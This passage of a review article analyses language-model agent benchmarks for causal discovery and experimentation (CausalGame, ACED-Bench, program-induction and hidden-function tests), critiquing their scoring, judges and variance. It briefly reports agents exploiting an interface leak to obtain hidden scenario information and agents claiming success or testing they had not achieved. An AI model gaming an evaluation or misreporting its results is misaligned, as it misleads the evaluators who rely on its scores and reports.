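Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average in the main, multi-turn mode (68.0%), followed by GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort (67.8%). Submitting the initial design unchanged gave 49.0%, random designs gave 52.0%, and setting everything to 50 gave 52.7%. When language models analysed ten random deployments and then chose a design, they averaged 57.5%. Grok 4.20 (50.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (49.5%) did no better than random designs.

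Chen and colleagues conclude that all the models fail to identify the hidden mechanisms. The averages support this less well than they seem to, because the scenarios differ so much:

| Scenario | Average of all models | Best model's average | Needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna Trap, basic | 67.2% | 80.0% | 75% |
| Antenna Trap, no selection bias | 74.3% | 84.0% | 75% |
| Antenna Trap, good starting design | 77.5% | 92.6% | 75% |
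| Deployment Zone, basic | 60.4% | 73.6% | 75% |
| Deployment Zone, no selection bias | 70.8% | 73.5% | 75% |
| Deployment Zone, conditions change | 32.7% | 34.7% | 75% |
| Weather | 25.3% | 32.5% | 55% |

The sixth row looks like a fault in the test. Every model averaged between 30.9% and 34.7%. If every design had the same true survival rate of 32.7%, chance alone would make scores vary by about 1.5 points from one trial to the next, and the reported variation is 1.4 points. So the designs the agents submitted seem to have made no difference to their scores.

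The weather results are also odd. Under the published equations, even the worst design should bring back 30% of the drones, because heavy antenna armour saves nearly all those that fly in storms. The models averaged 25%, so the simulator must include something the equations leave out.

Without these two scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5's average rises from 68.0% to 74.4%, just under the winning threshold. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the Deployment Zone games, where the model averaged 69.9%, compared with 79.0% in the Antenna Trap.

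Some scenarios can also be won without much insight. Besides the four games that can be won by setting every value to 50, the Antenna Trap with a good starting design can be won by changing nothing. MiMo-V2-Flash lost that game. It saw that past drones with an antenna value of 5 had only been hit in light wind, decided that the antenna was too weak, and raised the value to 15. Survival in its test batches was 45% and then 40%. It then settled on 10 and finished with 53.2%. This is a real failure of causal reasoning, because the agent had two results against its hypothesis and still moved the antenna value in the wrong direction from its starting point.

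Comparing the basic games with versions that have no selection bias gives the clearest evidence that the distorted data mislead models. Removing the bias raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5% in the multi-turn mode and from 65.4% to 72.6% in the single-turn mode. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect is slightly larger in the multi-turn mode because of a feedback loop, in which biased records lead to poor deployments that produce more misleading data, but the 1.5-point difference between the two effects is too small to support that explanation.

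### Reasoning effort, scaffolding and other benchmarks

More reasoning didn't help noticeably. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its standard setting, 67.8% at high effort and 65.4% at the highest. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 58.7% without its thinking mode and 59.1% with it. With three trials per scenario, a model's average has a standard error of roughly one point, so these differences could be due to chance, and a gain of two points could easily go unnoticed. The order of the leading models is uncertain for the same reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro was first on CausalGame's *Leaderboard* in June with 70.9%, but it scored 64.6% in the July results and tied for tenth.

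The software around the model mattered more. In the single-turn mode, the model writes code that runs the whole investigation. In the multi-turn mode, it calls one tool at a time and must explain its reasoning before each call. Switching from single-turn to multi-turn raised GPT-5.5's score by 6.6 to 9.4 points, depending on the reasoning setting, and lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 10.3. Chen and colleagues caution that the modes differ in several ways.

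They also tested five models in OpenCode, a coding-agent program that keeps a memory and lets the model write and run its own analyses. All five improved on their multi-turn scores, by 6.9 points on average. GPT-5.2, one of the weakest models, gained 13.9 points and reached about 72%, above every model in the multi-turn mode. The framework is therefore at least part of the bottleneck, although MBZUAI concludes that the bottleneck is the models' ability to identify mechanisms and not the framework. Agents in Causal-Discovery-Bench also did much better once they had statistical functions.

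CausalGame scores correlate only weakly with scores on other benchmarks. The strongest rank correlation is with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, at 0.48 for the multi-turn mode and 0.46 for the single-turn mode. Correlations with the other benchmarks, which include tests of coding, tool use and long documents, are all below 0.35. MBZUAI takes this as evidence that causal thinking is a largely separate ability.

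Noise in the scores could explain part of the weak correlation with other tests. CausalGame's two modes correlate with each other at only 0.65. If that reflects how reliable the scores are, even a perfectly measured ability that fully determined them apart from noise would correlate with them at about √0.65, or 0.8. Correcting for this would raise a correlation of 0.35 to only 0.43, so noise isn't the whole explanation. But the scores also depend on scaffolding and on scenarios where the design seems not to matter, so they could correlate weakly with other tests without measuring a separate ability.

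The models Chen and colleagues tested are also no longer the newest, and they include none of the four that made the smallest errors on Causal-Discovery-Bench's nonlinear systems.

### How language models judge the reports

The survival rate is a computed score, but the score for the written report comes from three language models: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Next-80B. Each judge is supposed to receive a description of the true mechanism, the simulator's results, the agent's final reflection and a summary of its actions. It then gives zero, half or full credit on six criteria:

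| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names the true causal chain | 5 |
| Points out the misleading correlation and explains it | 4 |
| Gives a chain of at least two steps and a way to test it | 2 |
| Supports its conclusions with specific results | 2 |
| Admits specific mistakes or doubts | 2 |
| Links data to conclusions | 1 |

The first three criteria make up the causal-reasoning score. On each, 87% to 92% of sessions got no credit and 5% to 7% got full credit.

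The judges agreed well on the last three criteria, with a reliability of 0.85 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On the causal criteria, reliability was 0.61 to 0.64. These figures are for the average of three judges. For a single judge, reliability on the causal criteria would be only about 0.35. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the large number of zeros, which does depress this statistic. But they compared the judges only with one another, so they could not tell whether all three were too strict.

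The near-zero scores may understate what the agents knew, for several reasons. The published prompt templates define success as survival and don't mention an explanation. An agent can test the antenna at 0, see that it works and never believe the misleading correlation, but it will get none of the four points for the trap unless it also describes the trap. The judges see only a summary of what happened during the game and are told to give no credit if the evidence is insufficient.

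The most serious problem appears in one of the three judged sessions that Chen and colleagues print as examples. The judge gave zero for the causal chain and for the trap because, according to its comments, it had not received the description of the true mechanism. One case doesn't show how often this happened, but a missing description would produce exactly the zeros that the study reports. Counting such comments across all sessions would show how common the problem was.

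However, some of the judges' scores do match what we would expect. In the Antenna Trap, the average score for naming the causal chain rose from 0.05 in the sessions with the lowest survival to 0.42 in those with the highest. In the Deployment Zone games, only two sessions reached the top survival group, and both got zero for causal reasoning, which is plausible because agents can find the right shield and module by trial and error. The rubric therefore seems to measure something real, but the 5–7% is better read as the share of reports that fully explain the mechanism than as the share of agents that understood it.

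Some of the other conclusions from the rubric are weaker. Chen and colleagues label 68.4% of the multi-turn sessions "No Engagement", meaning that the agent neither designed meaningful experiments nor identified a mechanism. Yet the agent got zero for supporting its conclusions with experimental results in only 29% of sessions, so the label can't be right for most of the sessions it was given to.

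The CausalGame paper also reports that causal reasoning protects agents from trusting small samples. Among sessions with 75% to 85% survival during exploration, survival rose 3.0 points in the final test for designs with full causal credit and fell 4.5 points for the others. Luck would produce the same pattern, because an agent that picks its best batch out of ten will often pick a lucky one, and the design's survival rate will then fall in the final test. Agents that found the mechanism are more likely to have a design that is actually that good.

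As a check that doesn't depend on judges, Chen and colleagues examined the designs that agents tried in 504 sessions of the Antenna Trap. In 74.4% of the sessions, the agent tried no more than two values for at least one component. Chen and colleagues count this as a failure to explore, but a careful experimenter would also hold the other components fixed to isolate the antenna's effect. In 9.7% of the sessions, the agent tried an antenna value of 5 or less and still submitted 10 or more, which is a better sign of failure.

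The reports are also weaker evidence because agents write them after seeing the final result. MiMo-V2-Flash wrote in its reflection that the antenna itself had been the problem, although it had just submitted a design based on the opposite belief. In 39 sessions, about 1.5% of the total, agents claimed success for designs that clearly missed the threshold. A test of understanding that the simulator could score would avoid these problems. For example, before the final test, the agent could predict how many drones would survive if their antennas were already broken at take-off, and the simulator could check the answer.

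### Information leaks and the validity of exact scores

Some agents obtained hidden information about the scenario through the interface, which raised survival in the affected runs by an average of 18.5 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 30 models. Chen and colleagues patched the interface, and the main results come from runs after the patch. The simulator counted the surviving drones correctly in the affected runs too, but the count was not evidence of what the agents had learned by experiment. A benchmark's designers therefore have to check separately that experiments are the only way to get the answer, for instance by reading the agents' reports for facts that their data could not have shown.

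## ACED: diagnosing and repairing a failing system

In CausalGame, an agent could find a design that worked without understanding why, and language models judged its written explanation. ACED-Bench, which Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues released in October 2026, also has agents improve a system by experiment, but it uses fixed rules to check both the repair and the explanation. In one part, ACED-REPAIR, the agent has to find and correct the fault in an underperforming production system, such as a greenhouse. In the other, ACED-QUERY, the agent answers a specific question about a hidden causal model.

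### A greenhouse with a hidden fault

Each REPAIR system, or "world", combines one of nine causal structures with one of ten domains, such as fish farming, battery manufacturing, clinical care and water treatment. The structure determines the graph around a hidden cause. The domain supplies realistic names, units and ranges, and code draws the remaining numbers at random. There are 540 test worlds.

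In one greenhouse, the irrigation system runs 12.1 times a day, although the crop would do best with 25.6. The wrong frequency stops the plants from absorbing micronutrients, which damages the leaves after two further hidden stages. The other variables either reveal this fault, hide it or have nothing to do with it:

| Role | In this greenhouse | Relation to the yield |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the fault | irrigation frequency | correcting it raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 g per m² per week |
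| Marker | dead leaf tissue | a measurable sign of the hidden fault |
| Treatments of the symptoms | three controls | they relieve the damage but leave the fault in place |
| Harmful controls | three controls | they lower the yield above a certain dose |
| Decoys | canopy temperature, soil moisture | they correlate with the yield only because both depend on when the crop was planted |

In another greenhouse, irrigation might be a decoy, because the program assigns the roles to names at random. Knowledge of horticulture therefore gives an agent no advantage. Before a world enters the benchmark, a program confirms that the best repair works, that the decoys have no effect and that the marker moves with the hidden cause. It finds the best repair by searching single controls and combinations of up to three, at various doses.

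### Fifteen experiments and a two-part grade

The agent reads a report on the situation and can run 15 experiments, which it describes in ordinary language. A fixed parser, Claude Opus 4.8, translates each request into a simulator query. The parser seems to have little influence on the scores. A simple word-matching program made the same decision as the parser on 99.3% of 23,975 distinct requests, and replacing the parser with another Claude model changed none of the verdicts on 1,132 proposed repairs.

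In the standard version, the agent sees its own notes but not the earlier conversation, so it loses any measurement it didn't write down.

At the end, the agent proposes a repair and gives a causal account of the fault. The simulator applies the repair and calculates how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

$$\text{benefit} = \frac{Y_{\text{proposed}} - Y_{\text{untreated}}}{Y_{\text{best}} - Y_{\text{untreated}}}.$$

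If the output is 70 untreated, 95 under the best repair and 90 under the proposed one, the benefit is 20/25, or 0.8, and the repair fails because the threshold is 0.9. In the greenhouse, a repair would have to raise the yield to at least 1,005. An agent can therefore find the right control and still fail because its dose is too far off.

The account must name a valid marker, list the decoys and state whether each control that matters raises or lowers the output. The program scores the list of decoys by its overlap with the true list. For example, if the agent names canopy temperature and one wrong variable, the two lists share one of three distinct items, so the overlap is 1/3. The program accepts an answer only if both the repair and the account pass.

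### Where the models stop

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on a smaller evaluation set, which appears to have 54 worlds, since the published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 54. They ran three of the models three times each. The table shows averages for those three and single-run results for two others.

| Model | No working repair | Working repair but failed account | Accepted |
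|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 20% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85% | 11% | 4% |

Chen and colleagues also tracked milestones within each run, such as whether the agent ever tried a repair that works. Agents that tried one almost always recommended it, so most failures came from not finding a working repair rather than not recognising one. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that most errors in Causal-Discovery-Bench arose before the agent had run a suitable experiment.

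Claude Opus 5.5 gave an adequate account for 46% of its working repairs, compared with 80% for GPT-6 Astra and 73% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Its fix rate (the share of worlds with a working repair) was 15 points below Astra's, but its acceptance rate was 25 points below. One possible reason is that an agent can stop experimenting once it has a good repair, before testing what the other controls do.

In two of the nine structures, competing causes and hidden subtypes, the agents repaired almost no worlds, probably because testing one control at a time and comparing averages works badly there. Suppose two faults each lower the output by 15. Correcting either one alone achieves a benefit of only 0.5. Or suppose a control raises the output of half the units by 20 and lowers that of the other half by 15. The average rises by only 2.5, which an agent could easily mistake for noise, although the control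 strongly affects every unit.

### Variation between identical runs

Scores varied a lot between runs of the same protocol. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate was 43% in its first run, 22% in the second and 31% in the third. Astra's was 41%, 48% and 39%, and Claude Opus 5.5's was 17%, 17% and 19%. After the first run, Sol appeared slightly better than Astra, but its three-run average was 11 points lower.

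The difference between Sol's first two runs has a p-value of 0.003. Chen and colleagues made 12 such comparisons between repeated runs, and if these were independent, at least one would give a value that low by chance about 3% or 4% of the time. The difference may therefore be due to chance, or something may have changed between the runs, such as how the provider served the model. Either way, a ranking based on one run per model is unreliable, and the nine models that ran once could easily change places with their neighbours if they were run again.

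### Full histories and larger budgets

To test the effect of memory, Chen and colleagues gave five models the whole conversation at every turn. They compare each result with the model's first run, and on that basis Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56% and Sol's stayed at 43%. But Sol's first run was its best by far. Comparing with the average of all three runs, where there are three, gives a more consistent picture:

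| Model | Fix rate with notes | Fix rate with full history | Accepted with notes | Accepted with full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 65% | 43% | 56% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 52% | 32% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 52% | 17% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33% | 26% | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 33% | 4% | 19% |

Four of the five models found more repairs with the full history, by 8 to 19 points. Each of these models ran only once with it, so the size of each model's gain is uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the full history helped with the repairs but hardly changed the acceptance rate, which suggests that forgotten measurements weren't the main problem with its accounts.

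A larger budget may have helped more with those. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 48% of the worlds and had 30% of its answers accepted with 30 experiments, compared with 26% and 13% with eight. The share of its working repairs that had an adequate account rose from 46% with 15 experiments to 62% with 30, but the 62% is 16 out of 26 repairs, so the increase could be due to chance.

Memory has an even larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% when the software kept the model's private reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6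 Sol, whose score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to OpenAI, the standard software dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long and deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own software, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found the same pattern in its own tests. In ACED, sending the conversation back to a model does not necessarily restore the model's earlier private reasoning. The full-history runs may therefore understate how much better the models would do with the memory they have in ordinary products.

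### Repairs by script

Chen and colleagues also wrote simple programs that use the same simulator and grader. The best one starts with a batch of passive observations and ranks every control by how strongly its level correlates with the output. It then experiments on the top three controls, raising and lowering each one, and searches for the best dose of the one or two most effective. The program uses correlation only to choose what to test, so a decoy can waste an experiment but shouldn't end up in the repair.

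In the comparison with the agents, this program repaired 51% of the worlds, and Astra, the best agent, repaired 53%. On all 540 test worlds, the program repaired 52.8%. A program that tried random controls at random doses repaired 8.3%. Programs that first inferred a causal graph, using the PC algorithm or one of two alternatives, repaired 40% to 45%.

Inferring a graph made the results worse, probably because these programs test only the controls that the graph joins directly to the output. In the greenhouse, irrigation affects the yield through hidden damage, which is reflected in the amount of dead leaf tissue. Given that amount, irrigation may look independent of the yield, so PC would delete the line between them and the program would never test irrigation.

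The correlation program had advantages over Astra, so their tie doesn't show that they are equally good at diagnosis. The program keeps every measurement, which makes Astra's full-history run, where Astra repaired 65%, the fairer comparison. The program's design also relies on knowledge of how the worlds work, for instance that a good dose usually lies somewhere inside a control's range. The agents had to devise their own plan and also explain the fault. Even so, a fixed routine with no understanding of the system did as well as the best agent with notes and better than the other models, so systematic testing is enough for about half of the benchmark.

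The correlation program repaired none of the worlds with competing causes or hidden subtypes. If the nine structures are equally common, those two make up 120 of the 540 worlds, and the program repaired about 68% of the rest. These two structures are therefore the best place to look for reasoning that goes beyond testing the most promising controls in order.

### Memory, search and explanation

The full-history run gives a rough idea of how much each weakness contributes to Astra's failures. With notes only, the program rejected 57% of Astra's answers. With the full history, that fell by about 13 points, to 44%. In 9% of all answers, Astra had a working repair but gave a poor account, and in the other 35% it found no working repair.

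So forgetting explains roughly a quarter of the gap, and most of the rest comes from the search for a repair. Some of that search failure may come from poor causal reasoning, since an agent has to understand what a result implies to choose the next experiment well. If the two hardest structures are as common as the others, and Astra still repaired none of them with the full history, they may account for more than half of the 35 points.

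Models may also search too narrowly. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) had three open models look for the lowest point of an unknown mathematical function in 50 tries. The models usually made small changes to the best point so far. This worked well on functions with many good low points, where they beat CMA-ES, a classical search algorithm, on 82% of problems on average. They beat it on only 40% of problems based on physical systems, where the best point was isolated. With five variables instead of two, they beat it on 13 of 48.

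The same habit would hurt an agent's results in REPAIR. An agent that finds a treatment for the symptoms sees the output rise, and may use its remaining experiments to adjust the dose instead of trying other controls. Nobody has shown that agents do this, and the models in Redko and colleagues' study are weaker than Astra. One could settle the question from Chen and colleagues' logs by counting how many experiments an agent ran on a control after it first improved the output, and checking whether the agent had untested controls left.

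### ACED-QUERY: when the question is given

In QUERY, a language model writes a scenario on a topic such as hospital data or education. Code builds the underlying causal model, which has 10 to 30 observed variables that each take a few values, and computes the answers. The agent has four turns, so it can request data three times and then answer.

The easier questions, called QUAL, are yes-or-no questions about a stated relationship, such as whether one variable affects another. The harder set, CORE, has 60 decisions and ten questions in which the agent has to identify all the causes or effects of a variable. In one decision, the agent has to make a screening programme detect disorders earlier without adding to the burden of false positives. An expanded test panel raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves false positives almost unchanged. To find this out, the agent has to compare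 the options on both outcomes.

Chen and colleagues tested 17 models on CORE in four setups. In the first, the model guesses without data. In the second, it requests data and reads summaries. In the third, it can also write code. In the fourth, separate steps handle planning, analysis and interpretation.

| Solver | No data | Data | Data and code | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 83% | 86% | 94% |
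| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40% | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 83% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42% | 63% | 77% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 64% | 77% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 44% | 33% | 39% |

On the yes-or-no questions, the best agents scored between 98% and 100%, so they can evidently request and interpret the right data once told what to compare. A script written for the benchmark scored 96% on CORE with 10,000 rows per request, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5. The grading program accepts no answer to one CORE task, so the highest possible score is just under 99%.

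QUERY is easier than REPAIR in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having the question in advance. QUERY has no hidden causes and no doses to adjust, and the agent doesn't have to give a full account of the system. A better test would add a question to the REPAIR worlds, for example by telling the agent which three controls to compare.

Astra did best on REPAIR, so its low scores elsewhere are hard to attribute to a lack of reasoning ability. It also got only 76% of the yes-or-no questions right when it had data but no code, below GPT-4o's 84%. The interface may partly explain the low scores. The parser in QUERY, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted 93.8% of the requests from Claude models but only 79.4% of those from the others, and each rejection uses up one of the four turns. If rejections are independent, a Claude model has an 83% chance that all three of its requests succeed,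 while the other models have a 50% chance on average. In a test on nine models, Chen and colleagues replaced the four-turn limit with a cap on the number of data rows. With code, accuracy on decisions rose for eight of the nine models, and the average change across all nine was a gain of 7.3 points.

To find out where runs go wrong, the researchers had a language model read the logs and mark each turn that produced strong evidence for the right answer. In runs without a turn limit, agents that reached such evidence answered correctly 91% of the time. Among the runs that failed, 35% had also reached it. This measure is less reliable than REPAIR's milestones. The language model's labels agreed with a human's on about 85% of 48 turns. Also, a turn counts as strong evidence only if it supports the correct answer, so some of the correlation with success comes from the definition.

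### Random names and real diagnosis

The two parts also differ in the column for guessing without data. Claude Opus 5.5 got 49% of the CORE tasks right without seeing any data. Even if it answered all ten list questions correctly, it must have guessed at least 40% of the decisions correctly. Some of this is legitimate, since the scenario states which variables nobody can change, but the names and wording probably help too. Chen and colleagues tested for such clues by replacing the names with neutral labels, which made almost no difference. However, they tested only the yes-or-no questions, on which guessing was already no better than a coin flip, and not the decisions.

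REPAIR's random roles prevent this kind of guessing, so the benchmark isolates learning from experiments. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025), earlier models chose genetic and chemical experiments and did just as well when the results were shuffled. Those models must have been relying on prior knowledge alone. Astra cannot have repaired 53% of the REPAIR worlds that way, because the names contain no information and random trials repair only 8%. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) also found that a newer model, when adjusting neural networks that simulate physical systems, started from a sensible guess based on the task description and then changed its decisions in response to the results.

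But random roles also remove knowledge that a real engineer or doctor would use. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such knowledge improves predictions on 20 scientific datasets. Five language models predicted a number, such as the strength of a structural part, from a few measurements and up to 100 solved examples. The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. With five examples, adding the correct variable names raised the median R² by 0.343, while attaching the same names to the wrong variables raised it by 0.046. With 100 examples, the correct names raised it by 0.04.

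REPAIR agents see similarly mismatched names. In real diagnosis, where experiments are scarce and names are informative, the same models would probably do better than their REPAIR scores suggest. Random roles could also lower scores by leading a model to waste experiments on controls that would matter in a real greenhouse. Ma and colleagues found that models relied on the names' meanings at first, then gradually relied on them less as they saw more contrary examples. Running REPAIR with neutral labels would show how much of the difficulty comes from misleading names, and using names that match their roles would show how much real-world knowledge helps.

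Knowledge of the field doesn't seem to be enough, though. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from real records of drug and genetics laboratories. In each task, an agent sees what the scientists knew at the time and has to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Across five models, the agents met 47% of the criteria on identifying what something is and 21% of those on choosing or ranking options. None met any of the 13 criteria on which experiment should come first. The criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the best choice. The three researchers also work for a company that sells such tasks.

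*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) found similar problems when agents diagnosed faults in cloud computing systems, where names also mean what they appear to mean. Some agents didn't look elsewhere when the evidence went against their first idea. For example, after confirming that a service's connections were normal, they might not check the gateway's routing. Other agents named the right fault without collecting the evidence for it, which a test that checked only the diagnosis would have counted as a full success.

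In LabBench, Reilly and colleagues took five decisions that every model had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task. Astra then got all five right. One hint was to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. These results may overstate how easy the problem is to fix, because the people who wrote the hints knew the answers and each task ran only once with its hint. But the hint about distinguishing causes from bystanders is general enough to use in REPAIR, where it would apply to every decoy. Adding it to the standard prompt would be an easy way to test whether agents lack the principle or just fail to apply it.

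## Black-box programs and BoxingGym: inferring code and statistical models

ACED's agents know the names of all of a system's controls. In program induction, the learner sees only a system's inputs and outputs and has to find code that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Microsoft Excel does this on a small scale when a user reformats a few names by hand and Excel fills in the rest of the column.

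Suppose a hidden program takes a list of numbers and returns one number. It returns 8 for [2, 5, 8] and 9 for [3, 4, 9]. At least four short programs fit both examples, and the last three columns of the table show what each would return for other lists.

| Program | [2, 5, 8] | [3, 4, 9] | [1, 3, 6] | [7, 3, 5] | [6, 9, 2, 7, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| third number | 8 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| last number | 8 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
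| largest number | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| third-smallest number | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Querying [1, 3, 6] would not help, because all four programs return the same output for any three numbers in ascending order. Querying [7, 3, 5] would rule out two of them, and querying [6, 9, 2, 7, 4] would identify the right one, if it is among the four.

HypoSpace's Boolean expressions are also small programs, but they have only four possible inputs. A list program has infinitely many, so the learner can never try them all.

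### GPT-4o and the Bayesian learners

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested GPT-4o on three kinds of black box. The first was a set of 100 list programs. The second was a set of 46 formal languages, which are rules about which strings of letters are allowed, such as "some As followed by the same number of Bs". The third was an equation from economics for the value of a basket of goods:

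$$U = \Bigl(\sum_i a_i x_i^{\,r}\Bigr)^{1/r},$$

where $x_i$ is the quantity of good i. The model sees pairs of baskets and learns which of the two is worth more. From this it has to work out the weights $a_i$ and the exponent r.

In the passive condition, GPT-4o saw between 2 and 100 random observations. In the active condition, it started with ten observations and then chose up to 50 queries. Another version of GPT-4o scored the descriptions of the programs and languages from 0 to 10 by comparing them with the true rules. For the equations, the score was based on the error in the estimated numbers.

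With passive data, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten observations on all three tasks. Geng and colleagues compared it with Bayesian programs, which update the probability of each hypothesis with every observation, and these kept improving with more data. GPT-4o outperformed them on list programs and languages when there were very few observations, probably because it already had useful prior knowledge of such rules.

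However, the Bayesian programs had the advantage of hypothesis spaces designed to contain the true answer, and they tested hypotheses by computation, while GPT-4o worked in text. The comparison shows that GPT-4o didn't extract all the information in the observations, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o struggled to think of the right rule or to check it against 100 observations. Giving it a code interpreter would have helped to distinguish these two problems.

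GPT-4o did better when it could make its own queries, and it kept improving as it made more, though it still fell short of Bayesian inference. For the languages, part of the reason is simple. The passive observations are all strings that the rule allows, and no allowed string can contradict a rule that is too loose. If the true rule is "some As followed by the same number of Bs", then every observation also fits "some As followed by some Bs". But a learner who queries AAB finds out that the string isn't allowed. (A Bayesian learner can manage without such queries, since under the looser rule it would be a strange coincidence for the numbers to match every time.)

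In one session, the hidden rule was n As, then n Bs, then 2n Cs. GPT-4o at first let the numbers of As and Bs vary. The black box then rejected several of its test strings, including ABCCCC, and accepted one, AABBCCCC. GPT-4o then found the right rule.

Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 learned more from additional passive data, but its final results weren't clearly better than the others'. Queries didn't help GPT-4o on a fourth task, inferring the winning condition of a board game. Each query in that task required GPT-4o to set up a board, choose a move and predict the result.

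### Queries from another model

To find out why queries help, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the results of queries from its own active sessions as a finished list, and it did worse than it had in those sessions. Llama 3.3 70B did about as well with GPT-4o's queries as with random observations, or slightly better, but worse than with its own queries. For the Bayesian programs, GPT-4o's queries were not consistently more informative than random observations.

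Geng and colleagues conclude that queries help mainly because a model uses them to test its own beliefs. This is plausible, and psychologists have found the same in people. A query that separates "third number" from "last number" is of little use to a learner considering "largest number". Their conclusion would also explain why supplied interventions raised accuracy so much in CausaLab, where the researchers chose them to rule out as many graphs as possible.

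But the passive model missed out on something else too. In the active sessions, GPT-4o stopped after every five queries to write down an analysis. Geng and colleagues compared four versions of this step (scores are out of 100):

| What GPT-4o writes between queries | List programs | Languages | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 43.4 | 24.1 | 34.8 |
| a description of its hypothesis | 47.6 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
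| its hypothesis as a Python program | 19.2 | 22.8 | 39.9 |
| a free analysis of the data | 50.8 | 34.7 | 38.0 |

The free analysis alone added 3 to 11 points, so some of the benefit of active learning may come from regular note-taking, which a passive learner could also do. An easy control would show the passive model the same results five at a time and ask for an analysis after each batch.

In the third row, writing a Python program more than halved the score, which is surprising for a task where the answer is a program. GPT-4o apparently never ran the code it wrote. But in the blicket test, software ran the models' Python hypotheses on the data, and scores rose. Writing code may not help a model much unless something runs it.

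### Overcomplication and overlooking

Geng and colleagues also examined 20 of GPT-4o's worst passive answers on each task and sorted them into two failure modes. In overcomplication, the model reads too much into the data and proposes a needlessly complex rule. In overlooking, it neglects the data or proposes a rule that is too vague. Overcomplication accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on list programs, and overlooking for 16 of the 20 on equations. On languages, eight failures were overcomplication, 11 were overlooking and one was neither.

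The distinction is less clear in the published examples. In the example of overcomplication, the hidden program returns the third number in a list, but GPT-4o answered that it returns the third smallest. The first observation in its prompt was that [97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51] gives 5. The third-smallest number in that list is 51, so GPT-4o had overlooked the data in this example too.

In the example of overlooking, the true weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with an exponent r of 0.4. GPT-4o proposed 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with an exponent of 0.5, and wrote that it had tested various combinations. But its equation gives the wrong answer for the first pair of baskets in the prompt. Raising U to the power r, which doesn't change the order, gives 6.8 for the basket that was actually worth more and 7.3 for the other.

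In both cases, checking the answer against a single observation would have exposed the mistake. Agents in CausaLab's failed runs also often submitted hypotheses that contradicted their own data. Such checks don't expose a vague rule, because it fits every observation. When the language consisted of any string written three times in a row, GPT-4o answered that the strings were made of repeated patterns, which is true but leaves out the number of repetitions.

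### Newer models on hidden functions

Later models don't seem to plateau as GPT-4o did. *BBQ-Bench*, a student project by Wu, Zhang and Zhang, tested ten models released up to late 2025 on 20 hidden functions. Some take numbers, such as a test of whether x is prime, and others take strings, such as a function that returns the length of the longest palindrome you can make by deleting letters. The models could run Python and keep notes of up to 300 words. After each round of queries, a model predicted the outputs for a set of test inputs, and it solved the task if every prediction was right.

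Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 74 of 80 attempts (92.5%). It needed three queries to find 3a − 10b + 5c and four to find a cubic polynomial, in each case one per unknown coefficient. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both did better than 12 first-year MIT students, but the comparison is loose because the students had to describe each function in words instead of predicting outputs.

The weaker models often settled on a false hypothesis too early. One function shifts the letters of a string along the alphabet, moving the alphabetically lowest letter by one place, the second lowest by two, and so on. GPT-4.1 queried only strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order, and concluded that the shift depends on a letter's position in the string. Both rules give the same output on such strings. GPT-4.1 first tried an unsorted string on the 19th query, but didn't notice that the result contradicted its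 rule.

More data made GPT-4.1 worse at this task. When it saw only the sample pairs supplied with the task, it guessed the rule correctly in 13 of 200 attempts. Wu and colleagues then ran ten long sessions in which it saw all its earlier queries but not its earlier notes. Only one of its 219 guesses was correct, and it made that guess before its first query. Since it couldn't see its earlier notes, the extra data must have caused the decline, perhaps because GPT-4.1 saw patterns in it that don't hold in general.

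### BoxingGym and expected information gain

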